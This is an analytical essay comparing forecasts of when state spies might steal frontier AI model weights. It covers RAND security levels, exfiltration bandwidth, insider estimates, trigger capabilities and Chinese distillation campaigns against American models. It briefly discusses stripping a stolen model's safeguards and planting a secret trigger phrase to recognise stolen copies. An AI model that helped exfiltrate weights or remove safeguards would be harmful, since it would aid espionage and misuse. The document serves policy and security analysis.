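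It is unclear whether the theft counts as an OC5 operation. In the scenario's May 2027, OpenBrain still cannot guarantee that its weights are safe from an OC5 effort, which China could mount with "a more intensive operation". That wording suggests the February operation was smaller. A company at SL3 can lose its weights to an OC4 operation, so the theft would not have required China's full strength.

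### Why file size and bandwidth matter

At every level, Dean requires a 95 per cent chance of preventing the matching grade of attacker from stealing the weights within two months. Success therefore depends partly on how fast a thief can move data out. Agent-2's weights take up roughly three terabytes, so copying them in two months requires an average of about 0.6 megabytes a second, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream. A defender who can hold all unauthorised traffic below that rate meets the time limit even if the thief is already inside.

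A model three times as large takes three times as long to steal over the same connection, and halving the rate at which the thief can send data doubles the time. Dean expected frontier models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink, as better algorithms let smaller models do the same work. If he was right, size protects weights most at about the time of the theft in the story, and less after that.

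Limiting network traffic does almost nothing to protect secrets. Dean compares a thief who needs one kilobyte a month of the most important research notes with one who needs two terabytes of weights. He says stealing the secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth, though by his own figures it is two billion times less. He therefore expects American companies to reach SL5 for secrets only in 2028, after a further three to six months of moving researchers, isolating networks and using AI systems to monitor staff.

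### Spies on the staff

The theft in the story needs inside help, and Dean estimates how many insiders China might have. He counts employees with authorised access to more than a tenth of the 20 most useful kilobytes of sensitive information from the past month. Some are "compromised", meaning they leak it to the other side as spies or because someone has coerced them. He estimates that the compromised share rises from 0.5 per cent, the Manhattan Project's rate, to a peak of 1 per cent in 2026, as governments pay more attention to AI.

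Dean assumed that the leading American company had about 1,000 such employees in 2024 and would have about 2,000 through 2026. At his rates, about five of them would be leaking information at first and about 20 at the peak. If the company cut the group to 200, the chance of employing at least one leaker would still be 87 per cent at the peak rate, compared with 63 per cent at the starting rate. In Dean's scenario, China keeps one spy in place until August 2027, when the company cuts access again.

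These numbers are not very reliable. The Manhattan Project was a single wartime project in which some of the spies acted out of political conviction, so it may be a poor guide to engineers at a technology company in 2026. Its figure can also include only the spies historians know about. Dean's category covers people who know research secrets, some of whom may have no access to the servers that hold the weights, so his estimate is more useful for dating the loss of secrets than the theft of a model.

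### One theft or several?

After AI 2027 came out, a reader in an online discussion called it naive to think that China could steal the weights only once or twice. In the story, China already has people inside OpenBrain and understands how the company trains its models. The reader thought China could also copy the models' abilities by distillation.

One of the scenario's writers agreed that China could very plausibly have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well, and called the choice a toss-up. The team settled on a single theft mainly because OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make another one harder and slower, and because China was only two or three months behind for the rest of 2027, so it would gain less from a second theft.

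Someone who commented on the scenario before its release, but did not write it, pointed to its limits on uploads. Agent-3's file is about ten terabytes. After losing Agent-2, OpenBrain closes many high-capacity connections out of its data centres, so a similar theft would take more than three months. An OC5 operation might still succeed, but American intelligence agencies believe they would see China preparing one. The commenter added that OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so two successful thefts would take two-thirds of them.

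The same commenter had since lost some confidence in the upload limits, because developers were building smaller models and improving them more through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. A thief might be able to distil what a model learned from reinforcement learning, or compress the model, and so have much less data to move. If the useful part of a ten-terabyte model fitted into one terabyte, a theft that should take three months would take nine days. The commenter now guessed that China would have stolen at least the results of reinforcement learning again, and probably the full weights, although a single theft remained plausible.

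Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, also doubts that thieves get only "one chance", because security is hard. But he adds that if a state published a stolen model or sold access to it, the original developer could recognise it, for example by having trained it to respond to a secret phrase. A state that wants to steal again therefore has a reason to keep its copy private and use it for its own research.

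If upload limits are as weak as the commenter now thinks, the first theft should also come earlier than in the story. In the story, Chinese leaders wait for Agent-2 because they fear having only one chance to steal a model. With more chances, they could steal Agent-1 in 2026 and Agent-2 later.

### The most likely year and the middle year

In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo's team explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published the scenario. Their median dates, by which they thought AGI had an even chance of having arrived, were "somewhat longer". Reading February 2027 as the date by which they expected a theft would therefore be a mistake.

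*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, explains why a scenario's dates can be earlier than a forecast's. Events in AI 2027 run unrealistically smoothly. Any particular disruption, such as strict regulation, is unlikely, so a story without disruptions can be more likely than any other single story. But something will probably go wrong, and most disruptions would cause delay. MIRI put the middle of the range for the story's ending at around 2030 or 2031, not the end of 2027.

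For example, a forecaster might give a theft a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, with smaller chances after that. The most likely year is then 2027, but the cumulative chance does not pass 50 per cent until 2030. The AI 2027 team published no such figures for the theft itself, so the gap between the two dates in its forecast could be larger or smaller.

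Kokotajlo's team also warned that its forecasts through the end of 2026 were much better grounded than the later ones. Up to then, it could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the effect of AI on AI research dominates, and the team thought it plausible that events would move up to five times slower or faster. The scenario places the theft just after the end of 2026. It places China's decision to unify its AI effort before then, and that decision is the closest it comes to dating when models become a priority target. That date is less secure than others in the better-grounded period, because trends in computing power are little help in predicting what a political leader will do.

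### Gladstone AI's window of 2026 to 2028

Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, special forces operators and researchers at AI companies, about how the United States could run a national project to build superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI significantly more capable than people at every task. They write that if governments take seriously the idea that superintelligence would be a weapon of mass destruction, the data centres that train it "will become priority targets" for hostile intelligence services and special forces.

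The years come from their question about whether companies could secure their data centres in time for superintelligence-scale training runs "if they were executed in the 2026-28 era". This is a planning window, and they allow that superintelligence could be decades away. The window still comes closer than the other scenarios' dates to RAND's idea of an OC5 operation, because it concerns how highly states rank the target. Their condition is also political, since a government could believe that superintelligence was coming, and act on that belief, before anyone had built it.

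The order of events may therefore differ from AI 2027's, where China waits until a model has proved useful. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that if an American company got noticeably close to superintelligence, China would take what it needed to reproduce the work, sabotage the company and let its own companies finish. A theft triggered by visible progress could come months or years before the capability itself, in which case forecasts that date the theft by the capability's arrival would be too late.

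In the April 2025 report, an expert who works with the AI companies said that the next generation of models might already need SL4, and that reaching it would take at least 18 months to two years under current conditions. A company that started that month would finish between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. He and several other specialists thought SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. Reaching SL4 alone would take longer than Dean allowed for getting from SL3 to SL5, and even a company that started in 2025 would have trouble reaching SL5 before the end of the 2026–28 window.

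Harris and Harris also claim that thefts have already happened. During an earlier investigation, between 2022 and early 2024, company insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. In 2025 they judged that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company, and they recommended assuming that the Chinese government already knew all their algorithmic secrets. If these claims are true, leaks were already happening when Aschenbrenner forecast one for between June 2025 and June 2026.

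These claims are hard to check because the sources are anonymous and the public version of the report redacts many passages. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft doesn't settle whether the claims are true. Some of the insiders were also arguing for stronger security or for nationalising the companies, which gave them a motive to stress the danger, but that doesn't mean they were wrong about their own employers.

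Which asset matters depends on who steals it. In AI 2027, Russia routinely steals algorithmic secrets but gets little from them because it has no major AI project. Harris and Harris think Russia, which lacks the chips and talent to train a frontier model, may have enough computing power to run a stolen one. Russia would therefore have more reason to wait for the finished weights. China, with its strong AI companies, would benefit from stolen methods years before a decisive model existed. A forecast that states will steal algorithmic secrets before weights may hold for China but not for other states.

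### How the dates compare

The three accounts are not independent. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI, and Harris and Harris cite Aschenbrenner's essays and rely heavily on people inside the same few companies. All of them used RAND's 2024 report for what strong security would involve. They wrote within a year of each other, when many people at AI companies expected AGI before 2030. Their dates overlap in 2026 to 2028 mostly because of that shared expectation, and none of them claimed to have evidence that a state had set a date.

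| Source | Date given | Event dated | Trigger capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | June 2025 to June 2026 ("12-24 months") | Key algorithmic secrets leak to China | None; the secrets only have to exist |
| Situational Awareness | "Next few years" from June 2024 | AI becomes every intelligence agency's first priority | Governments recognise what AGI would mean |
| Situational Awareness | 2027, or mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Weights become decisive | AGI, above all automated AI research |
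| AI 2027 | Mid-2026 | China unifies its AI effort and intensifies its plans to steal weights | AI that speeds up AI research by about half |
| AI 2027 | February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | AI that triples the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Dean | Around the end of 2027 | American companies reach SL5 for weights | The theft, and increasingly capable models |
| Harris and Harris | By April 2025 | China already has the companies' algorithmic secrets | None |
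| Harris and Harris | Training runs of 2026 to 2028 | Data centres become priority targets | Superintelligence, if states see it as a weapon of mass destruction |

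## How far do the dates depend on how fast AI improves?

Most forecasts of theft name a capability that would make a model worth stealing and estimate when some model will have it, and forecasters can disagree about either part. Slower progress in automating AI research would push back the dates that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team gave, but a forecaster who thinks a state would want a model's hacking skills would not have to change the forecast.

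The triggers are the automation of AI research, offensive cyber ability (finding flaws in other people's software and breaking in through them) and general human-level ability. They now imply dates from September 2026 to 2050.

### Stretching AI 2027's calendar

AI 2027 is the easiest forecast to update because it gives a month for its main events and because Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, have since compared it with what happened. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) put the figure at 70 to 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used 75 per cent for his own forecast.

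The scenario came out in April 2025 and places the theft 22 months later, in February 2027. If AI improves at only 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the interval is 22 divided by 0.75, or 29.3 months, and the theft falls in September 2027. The table applies the same division to two other events and rounds to the nearest month.

| Pace relative to AI 2027 | China unifies its AI effort | Automated coder | China steals the weights |
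|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | July 2026 | January 2027 | February 2027 |
| 90% | September 2026 | March 2027 | April 2027 |
| 75% | December 2026 | August 2027 | September 2027 |
| 65% | March 2027 | December 2027 | February 2028 |
| 60% | May 2027 | March 2028 | May 2028 |

Lifland and colleagues did this calculation only for the automated coder, which they define as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 75 per cent of the pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 28. They call the result "mid-2027", though it works out at about the beginning of August. Their date is earlier than September because the automated coder arrives a month before the theft in the story, and the slower pace stretches that month to about six weeks. The story's "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone, arrives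 in March 2027, just after the theft.

The column on China matters most, because China's decision is the closest the scenario comes to making a model a priority target. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of that decision by August 2026. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would not have been due until December, so the lack of any sign in August is equally consistent with a slower version of the scenario and with China never making the decision.

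The timeline doesn't stretch evenly when AI progress slows, because companies keep improving their security at the same pace and spies take just as long to get hired. If the theft moves from February to September 2027, defenders gain seven months, which is more than half the time Dean allowed for getting from SL3 to SL5, but thieves also have seven more months to place people.

AI progress may also slow unevenly. In their February grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, so they adjusted the scenario with their own mathematical model as well as stretching it evenly. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the even stretch put that period between late 2027 and mid-2029, while the adjusted version put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The theft comes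 about a month into the period in the story, which would be about two months into the adjusted version, or roughly August 2028. That is half a year later than the even stretch gives.

### How firm is the pace figure?

The figure depends heavily on how the graders average their results. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58 to 66 per cent by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging the same results over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They preferred the categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less central. With the median of 84 per cent, the theft would happen in June 2027. With the lowest category figure of 58 per cent, it would happen a year later, in June 2028.

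The rise from 65 per cent in February to about 75 per cent in August does not show that AI sped up by that much, because the team dropped some older predictions between the two gradings. These included predictions of benchmark scores for mid-2025, which AI had fallen well short of. For example, the scenario had the best model reaching 85 per cent by then on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent.

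Other measures gave mixed results. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at either 104 or 66 per cent of the expected rate, depending on which of two curves the graders used. There were two because the curve the team first published contained an error.

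AI was well behind the scenario in how much it speeds up AI research, the measure most relevant to a thief. The team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, and its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the scenario's starting point. If China's motive is to do research faster, the theft should be delayed by more than the average pace of progress suggests, because the weights would be less useful in any given month than the scenario assumes.

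### When might AI automate AI research?

A 2026 IFP report on automated AI research describes this trigger more directly than most sources. IFP writes that if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research, "foreign adversaries will likely prioritize obtaining the model weights", because they could use them to automate the training of their own models. IFP cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation at 2028.

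Kokotajlo's team forecasts when the automated coder will arrive. This should happen before full automation of research, which also requires choosing which experiments to run. The team has changed its dates repeatedly. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but the median had moved later by publication. In July 2025 the team pushed back its median for the superhuman coder by a year and a half. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update made the team's forecasts slightly earlier again. The team, which calls itself the AI Futures Project, had published no newer timelines update by 24 November 2026.

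The August update includes a simple calculation based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the team tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in May 2028.

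The dates depend heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would put the automated coder in about September 2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, which would put it in about April 2030. That figure is the low end of a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much their own product helps them, and METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

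The team also made forecasts from the length of coding tasks and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs to each method, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple calculation before he chose his own uplift figures.

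The forecasters also adjust the model's results by judgement, which affects how late the trigger could come. Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70 per cent to 60, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 per cent to 80. By his estimate, a state waiting for this trigger would have a one-in-five chance of still waiting in January 2035.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts slower progress. It simplifies the AI Futures Project's model and uses deliberately conservative assumptions. At current rates of growth in computing power and algorithms, its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development is late 2032, four years after the date the company leaders gave. OC5 operations can run for years, so a state that expected the METR date and allowed two years for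 the theft would make its decision around 2030, while a state that accepted the company leaders' date would already have made it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, falls between the two. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 per cent, up from about 15 per cent, and called his guesses unstable. He thinks it more likely than not that the company leaders' date will pass without full automation, but the near doubling still matters to a company deciding when to protect its weights. For example, a company might accept at most a one-in-four chance of a fully automating model arriving before its defences are ready. Greenblatt's old estimate would let it finish those defences after 2028, but under his new one it would have to finish them before the end of that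 year.

All the dates in the August update assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The team had previously been unclear about this. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If governments or companies slowed AI development, the trigger would come later than forecast.

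Automation may also matter less than the forecasters expect. IFP notes that it might only keep progress on its present trend, for example if useful training data became the limit. A stolen model would then save a rival a great deal of labour without starting the runaway acceleration that Aschenbrenner feared. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026.

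### What if the trigger is human-level ability?

Aschenbrenner tied the value of weights to AGI, and the dates vary much more widely if AGI is the trigger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80 per cent. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would therefore give AGI only a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, half of 80, and the chance would not reach 50 per cent until later.

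The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If weights became decisive only at that point, Aschenbrenner's date would move from 2027 to the middle of the century. But a model could automate most AI research long before it met that definition, and a state interested in AI research would have no reason to wait until then to target its weights.

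The forecasters differ by two decades mainly because they expect different rates of progress. The definition does not explain the whole gap, because Kokotajlo's team sets about as high a bar, using AGI to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the online discussion of the August update, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for this was less than two and a half years away, so no later than early 2029.

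The same reader observed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not drawn closer over time. Lifland, whose dates are later, called this "somewhat concerning" because he and his colleagues work on the same model with the same data. He had reason to trust his caution, because in 2025 he moved the team's earlier model's date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown errors, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

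### Has a model already met the cyber trigger?

In AI 2027, China wants Agent-2 for research, but American officials are most interested in its use for cyberwarfare. The model is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and its owner can run thousands of copies at once. When officials learn this, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. A foreign government might react the same way to a similarly capable model.

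A model capable enough to be a priority target may already exist. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber ability under its own safety framework. If this ability is enough to make a state want the weights, the date is 2026, and forecasts that tie the date to automated research are one to six years too late.

A company's classification reflects its own view of what its model can do, and a foreign intelligence service may disagree. There may also have been no sudden change for a government to react to. In congressional testimony before Astra's release, *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argued that advances in cyber ability were in line with a long-running trend. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. A system in a 2024 government competition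 found one flaw in a widely used database program. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley found 15 previously unknown flaws using the models of the time, and later that year a Google system found about 20. These teams had different tools and budgets, so their totals show that ability rose but not how fast. If the trend is steady, there is no clear date when a model becomes worth a billion-dollar operation.

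Spies can also use some of these abilities without stealing a model. According to Meserole, attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced AI agents in several stages of their operations. That weakens the motive to steal the weights, but less so for the strongest models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. A state outside that group would have to steal the model, imitate it or build its own.

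Astra also shows that the cyber and research triggers need not occur together. It may have been enough to interest a spy agency, but when a reader asked whether it had affected the August forecast for automated coding, Lifland replied that it had not, because the team's model already accounts for a series of increasingly powerful systems.

| Trigger | Basis | Date now implied |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber ability | OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 |
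| Automated coder | AI 2027 at 75% pace | Mid-2027 |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median estimates of coding uplift | About May 2028 |
| Full automation of AI research | Company leaders, cited by IFP | 2028 |
| Full automation of AI research | Greenblatt | A little under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| More than 99% automation of AI research | METR | Late 2032 |
| AI matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Kokotajlo | By early 2029 |
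| AGI, by a demanding definition | Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | 2050, if before 2100 |

### Greenblatt's threshold for protection

In an online discussion of a plan for managing AI risk, Greenblatt also argued that a company would strongly want SL5 for its weights once AI made its research and development ten times faster. Soon afterwards, it would want the same level of protection for its algorithmic secrets and against outsiders secretly using its models on its own computers, for example to design weapons. He thought companies were not on track and expected a "huge scramble".

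"Ten times faster" can mean that software progress itself is ten times faster, or that AI supplies ten times as much research labour. Even with ten times the labour, a shortage of computing power might hold back progress. Greenblatt accepted that full protection might matter less in that case, though he would still want SL5. In AI 2027, Agent-3 provides the equivalent of 50,000 top coders working at 30 times human speed, yet algorithmic progress is only four times faster. Progress becomes ten times faster only after Agent-2 is stolen, so a company that waited for that threshold before reaching SL5 would be too late to prevent the theft.

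Greenblatt defined adequate security as an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. By top priority he meant one of the three or so most important cyber operations of the year, which is close to RAND's OC5. His standard is stricter than Dean's, which requires a 95 per cent chance of holding out for two months. If the risk were the same in every two-month period, a defence that only just met Dean's standard would have about a 54 per cent chance of lasting two years (0.95 to the twelfth power). To meet Greenblatt's, it would need a 98 to 99 per cent chance of surviving each period. Real risks are unlikely to be so constant, since an operation may prepare for a year and then carry out the theft in one night.

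A commenter who had worked in formal security first took Greenblatt to mean one of the top three priorities of the whole Chinese state, and replied that neither RAND's measures nor any others would give 80 per cent protection against that for two years. After Greenblatt clarified that he meant cyber operations, the commenter still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in constant use for that long. He said RAND's list left out many standard spying techniques, and he doubted that any company would adopt the measures on it, particularly the isolated network and the controls on suppliers. In his experience, organisations told what a given level of assurance required would refuse, put in something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.

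His claim about what companies will accept rests on experience, and the SL5 Task Force gives it some support by acknowledging in its draft that isolation could make some kinds of training impossible. His claim that nothing would work is harder to assess, because the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about it. The two-year period makes the standard especially hard to meet. At ten times the normal speed, two years of algorithmic progress would take about ten weeks, so a model would be out of date long before the two years ended. That helps a defender only if the spy has to start again with each new model, because a spy who kept his access could wait and take the newest one.

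Greenblatt asked what the commenter would do instead. The commenter leaned towards preparing for the consequences of a theft, since he thought security strict enough to prevent one would practically shut a company down. He doubted that companies would prepare either, because they would first have to accept that their defences were likely to fail.

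## Would a state choose to steal the weights?

Most of the forecasts so far assume that some state will mount an OC5 operation once a model has the trigger capability. A state that weighed the decision carefully would steal the weights only if its leaders believed that this particular model mattered and they had enough chips to run the copy. They would also have to think that no cheaper method would give them nearly the same abilities, that the copy would stay ahead of freely available models long enough to be useful, and that the gain would outweigh the risks of exposure and of tighter security afterwards.

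If a forecaster thought each of these five conditions 80 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent. Predicting theft from capability alone means assuming that all five are certain.

### What China's leaders seem to believe

Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* quotes a September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, which says that whoever masters AI will have "grasped the pulse of the times". Chen was writing about AI in general, and much of the article was about the threat it poses to the Communist Party's own security. His ministry would have the staff for a large operation. One European intelligence agency estimates that about 600,000 people work on intelligence and security for the Chinese state, and a full OC5 operation would take 1,000 people, or one in 600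 of them.

China has also begun to restrict its own models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that its commerce ministry proposed a ban in October on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also limit the overseas use of language models that officials judge "world-leading". If China wants to protect its own best models, it presumably sees some value in other countries' models too.

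Other policies suggest different priorities. In January eight Chinese government agencies published a plan to spread AI through manufacturing, with guidance on making models smaller and cheaper, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The weights of a huge model that only a few data centres can run would be of little use to factories. China's leaders could think AI extremely important without making any single American model a top priority.

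### What a thief could do with the weights

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that he calls hastily written, considers the possible uses of a stolen model. He thinks a thief would make little money selling access to one. A state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, and if the stolen model was unreleased, its developer could release its own best model and undercut the thief.

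He also doubts that weights would teach a thief much about building better models, since they reveal the architecture and little else. A model trained on its developer's internal documents would be an exception, because the thief could question it about the company's methods. One commenter doubted that today's models contain much information about how their developers trained them, but thought that the architecture alone might reveal more than Banerjee allowed. Banerjee added that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods already.

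Banerjee gives more weight to uses that depend on controlling the model. A thief could remove its safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. A state might also sell the weights to another government for $100 million or more, though he is unsure they would be worth that much. He sees the clearest value in stealing an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, for example by making it five times faster.

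Stealing the weights would mainly keep a trailing state from falling further behind. China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Suppose an American company starts to work five times faster while its Chinese rival continues at the old speed. After six months, the company has made 30 months of ordinary progress and the rival has made six, so the gap has grown from 6.5 months to 30.5. If the rival had stolen the model at the start and used it equally well, the gap would have almost disappeared, but the rival would not have taken the lead because the company would still have the model.

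### Chips as a limit on the thief

A state that stole a model's weights would need chips to use the model as well as its developer does. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. According to a July 2026 United Nations report cited by Mint, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The United Nations figures cover only the largest machines, so both ratios could be right.

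In an online discussion of stolen models, one participant argued that a small state could do little harm with one, because dangerous uses would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, which is hard to buy in secret. The participant was unsure about the cost.

Another participant described a company whose model can do 90 per cent of the work of AI research. The company needs two more generations of models to reach superintelligence, and each takes four months. A rival with a fifth of the computing power steals the model and needs 20 months for each generation. The company reaches superintelligence after eight months and the rival after 40. Without the theft, the rival would first have spent about 18 months building a comparable model, so it would have needed about 58 months in total. The theft saves the rival about 18 months but still leaves it 32 months behind. If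 the company had 16 times the rival's computing power, the rival would need more than ten years.

With these numbers, the thief can win the race only if the company stops or slows down a lot. The participant still considered theft dangerous because neither side would know these numbers. The company might fear that the thief could finish in as little as five months, and so cut back on safety work to stay ahead.

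The example probably overstates how much chips matter. It assumes that a fifth of the chips means a fifth of the speed, but a model that does AI research would also look for methods that need less computing power. A state could also concentrate its chips on one project, while American computing power is spread over several companies, which use much of it to serve customers. If China did this and the company it stole from held a quarter of the American total, the ratio of 16 to one would fall to four to one.

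Some uses need few chips. A state that wanted a model to find flaws in a particular enemy network, or to help design a weapon, might need it for only a few weeks. A shortage of chips therefore limits a state that wants to overtake American AI companies more than a state that wants a specific result.

Spies may also decide that chips are the better target. According to 80,000 Hours, US officials suspect that a woman who had an affair with the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was working with Chinese intelligence. They reportedly believe her task was to gather information and perhaps to press for sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Nobody has proved this, and Nvidia's board has said it has no reason to believe national security was compromised. Targeting chips would make sense, however, because they help a country train and run every later model, while stolen weights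 give it only one.

### Distillation as a cheaper route

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is the main alternative to stealing weights. In an early example described by The Straits Times, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual training examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

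Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, and AI companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models in secret and against the developers' terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three of them. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

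Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The distillation requests focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers Claude had already completed, which is valuable training material.

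Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't inspect the account records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals from copying it. It also favours limits on chip exports to China and presented the campaigns as an argument for them.

In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the accusation official in a memo. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reported. He claimed the campaigns produced models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he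 conceded the copies lacked the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Anthropic told two US senators in June that operators linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. They used almost 25,000 accounts, averaging about 26 conversations per account a day, which an enthusiastic ordinary customer might also have.

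The NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and argued that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired this way.

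Some details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the Chinese models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this alleges awareness, not direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes slightly further, saying that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice. Reuters found that Chinese government documents promote distillation for industry but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

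China has denied wrongdoing throughout. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to a PC Gamer headline. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the agencies' allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web. Chinese officials were milder in private. A US official told Reuters that at meetings in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no commitments.

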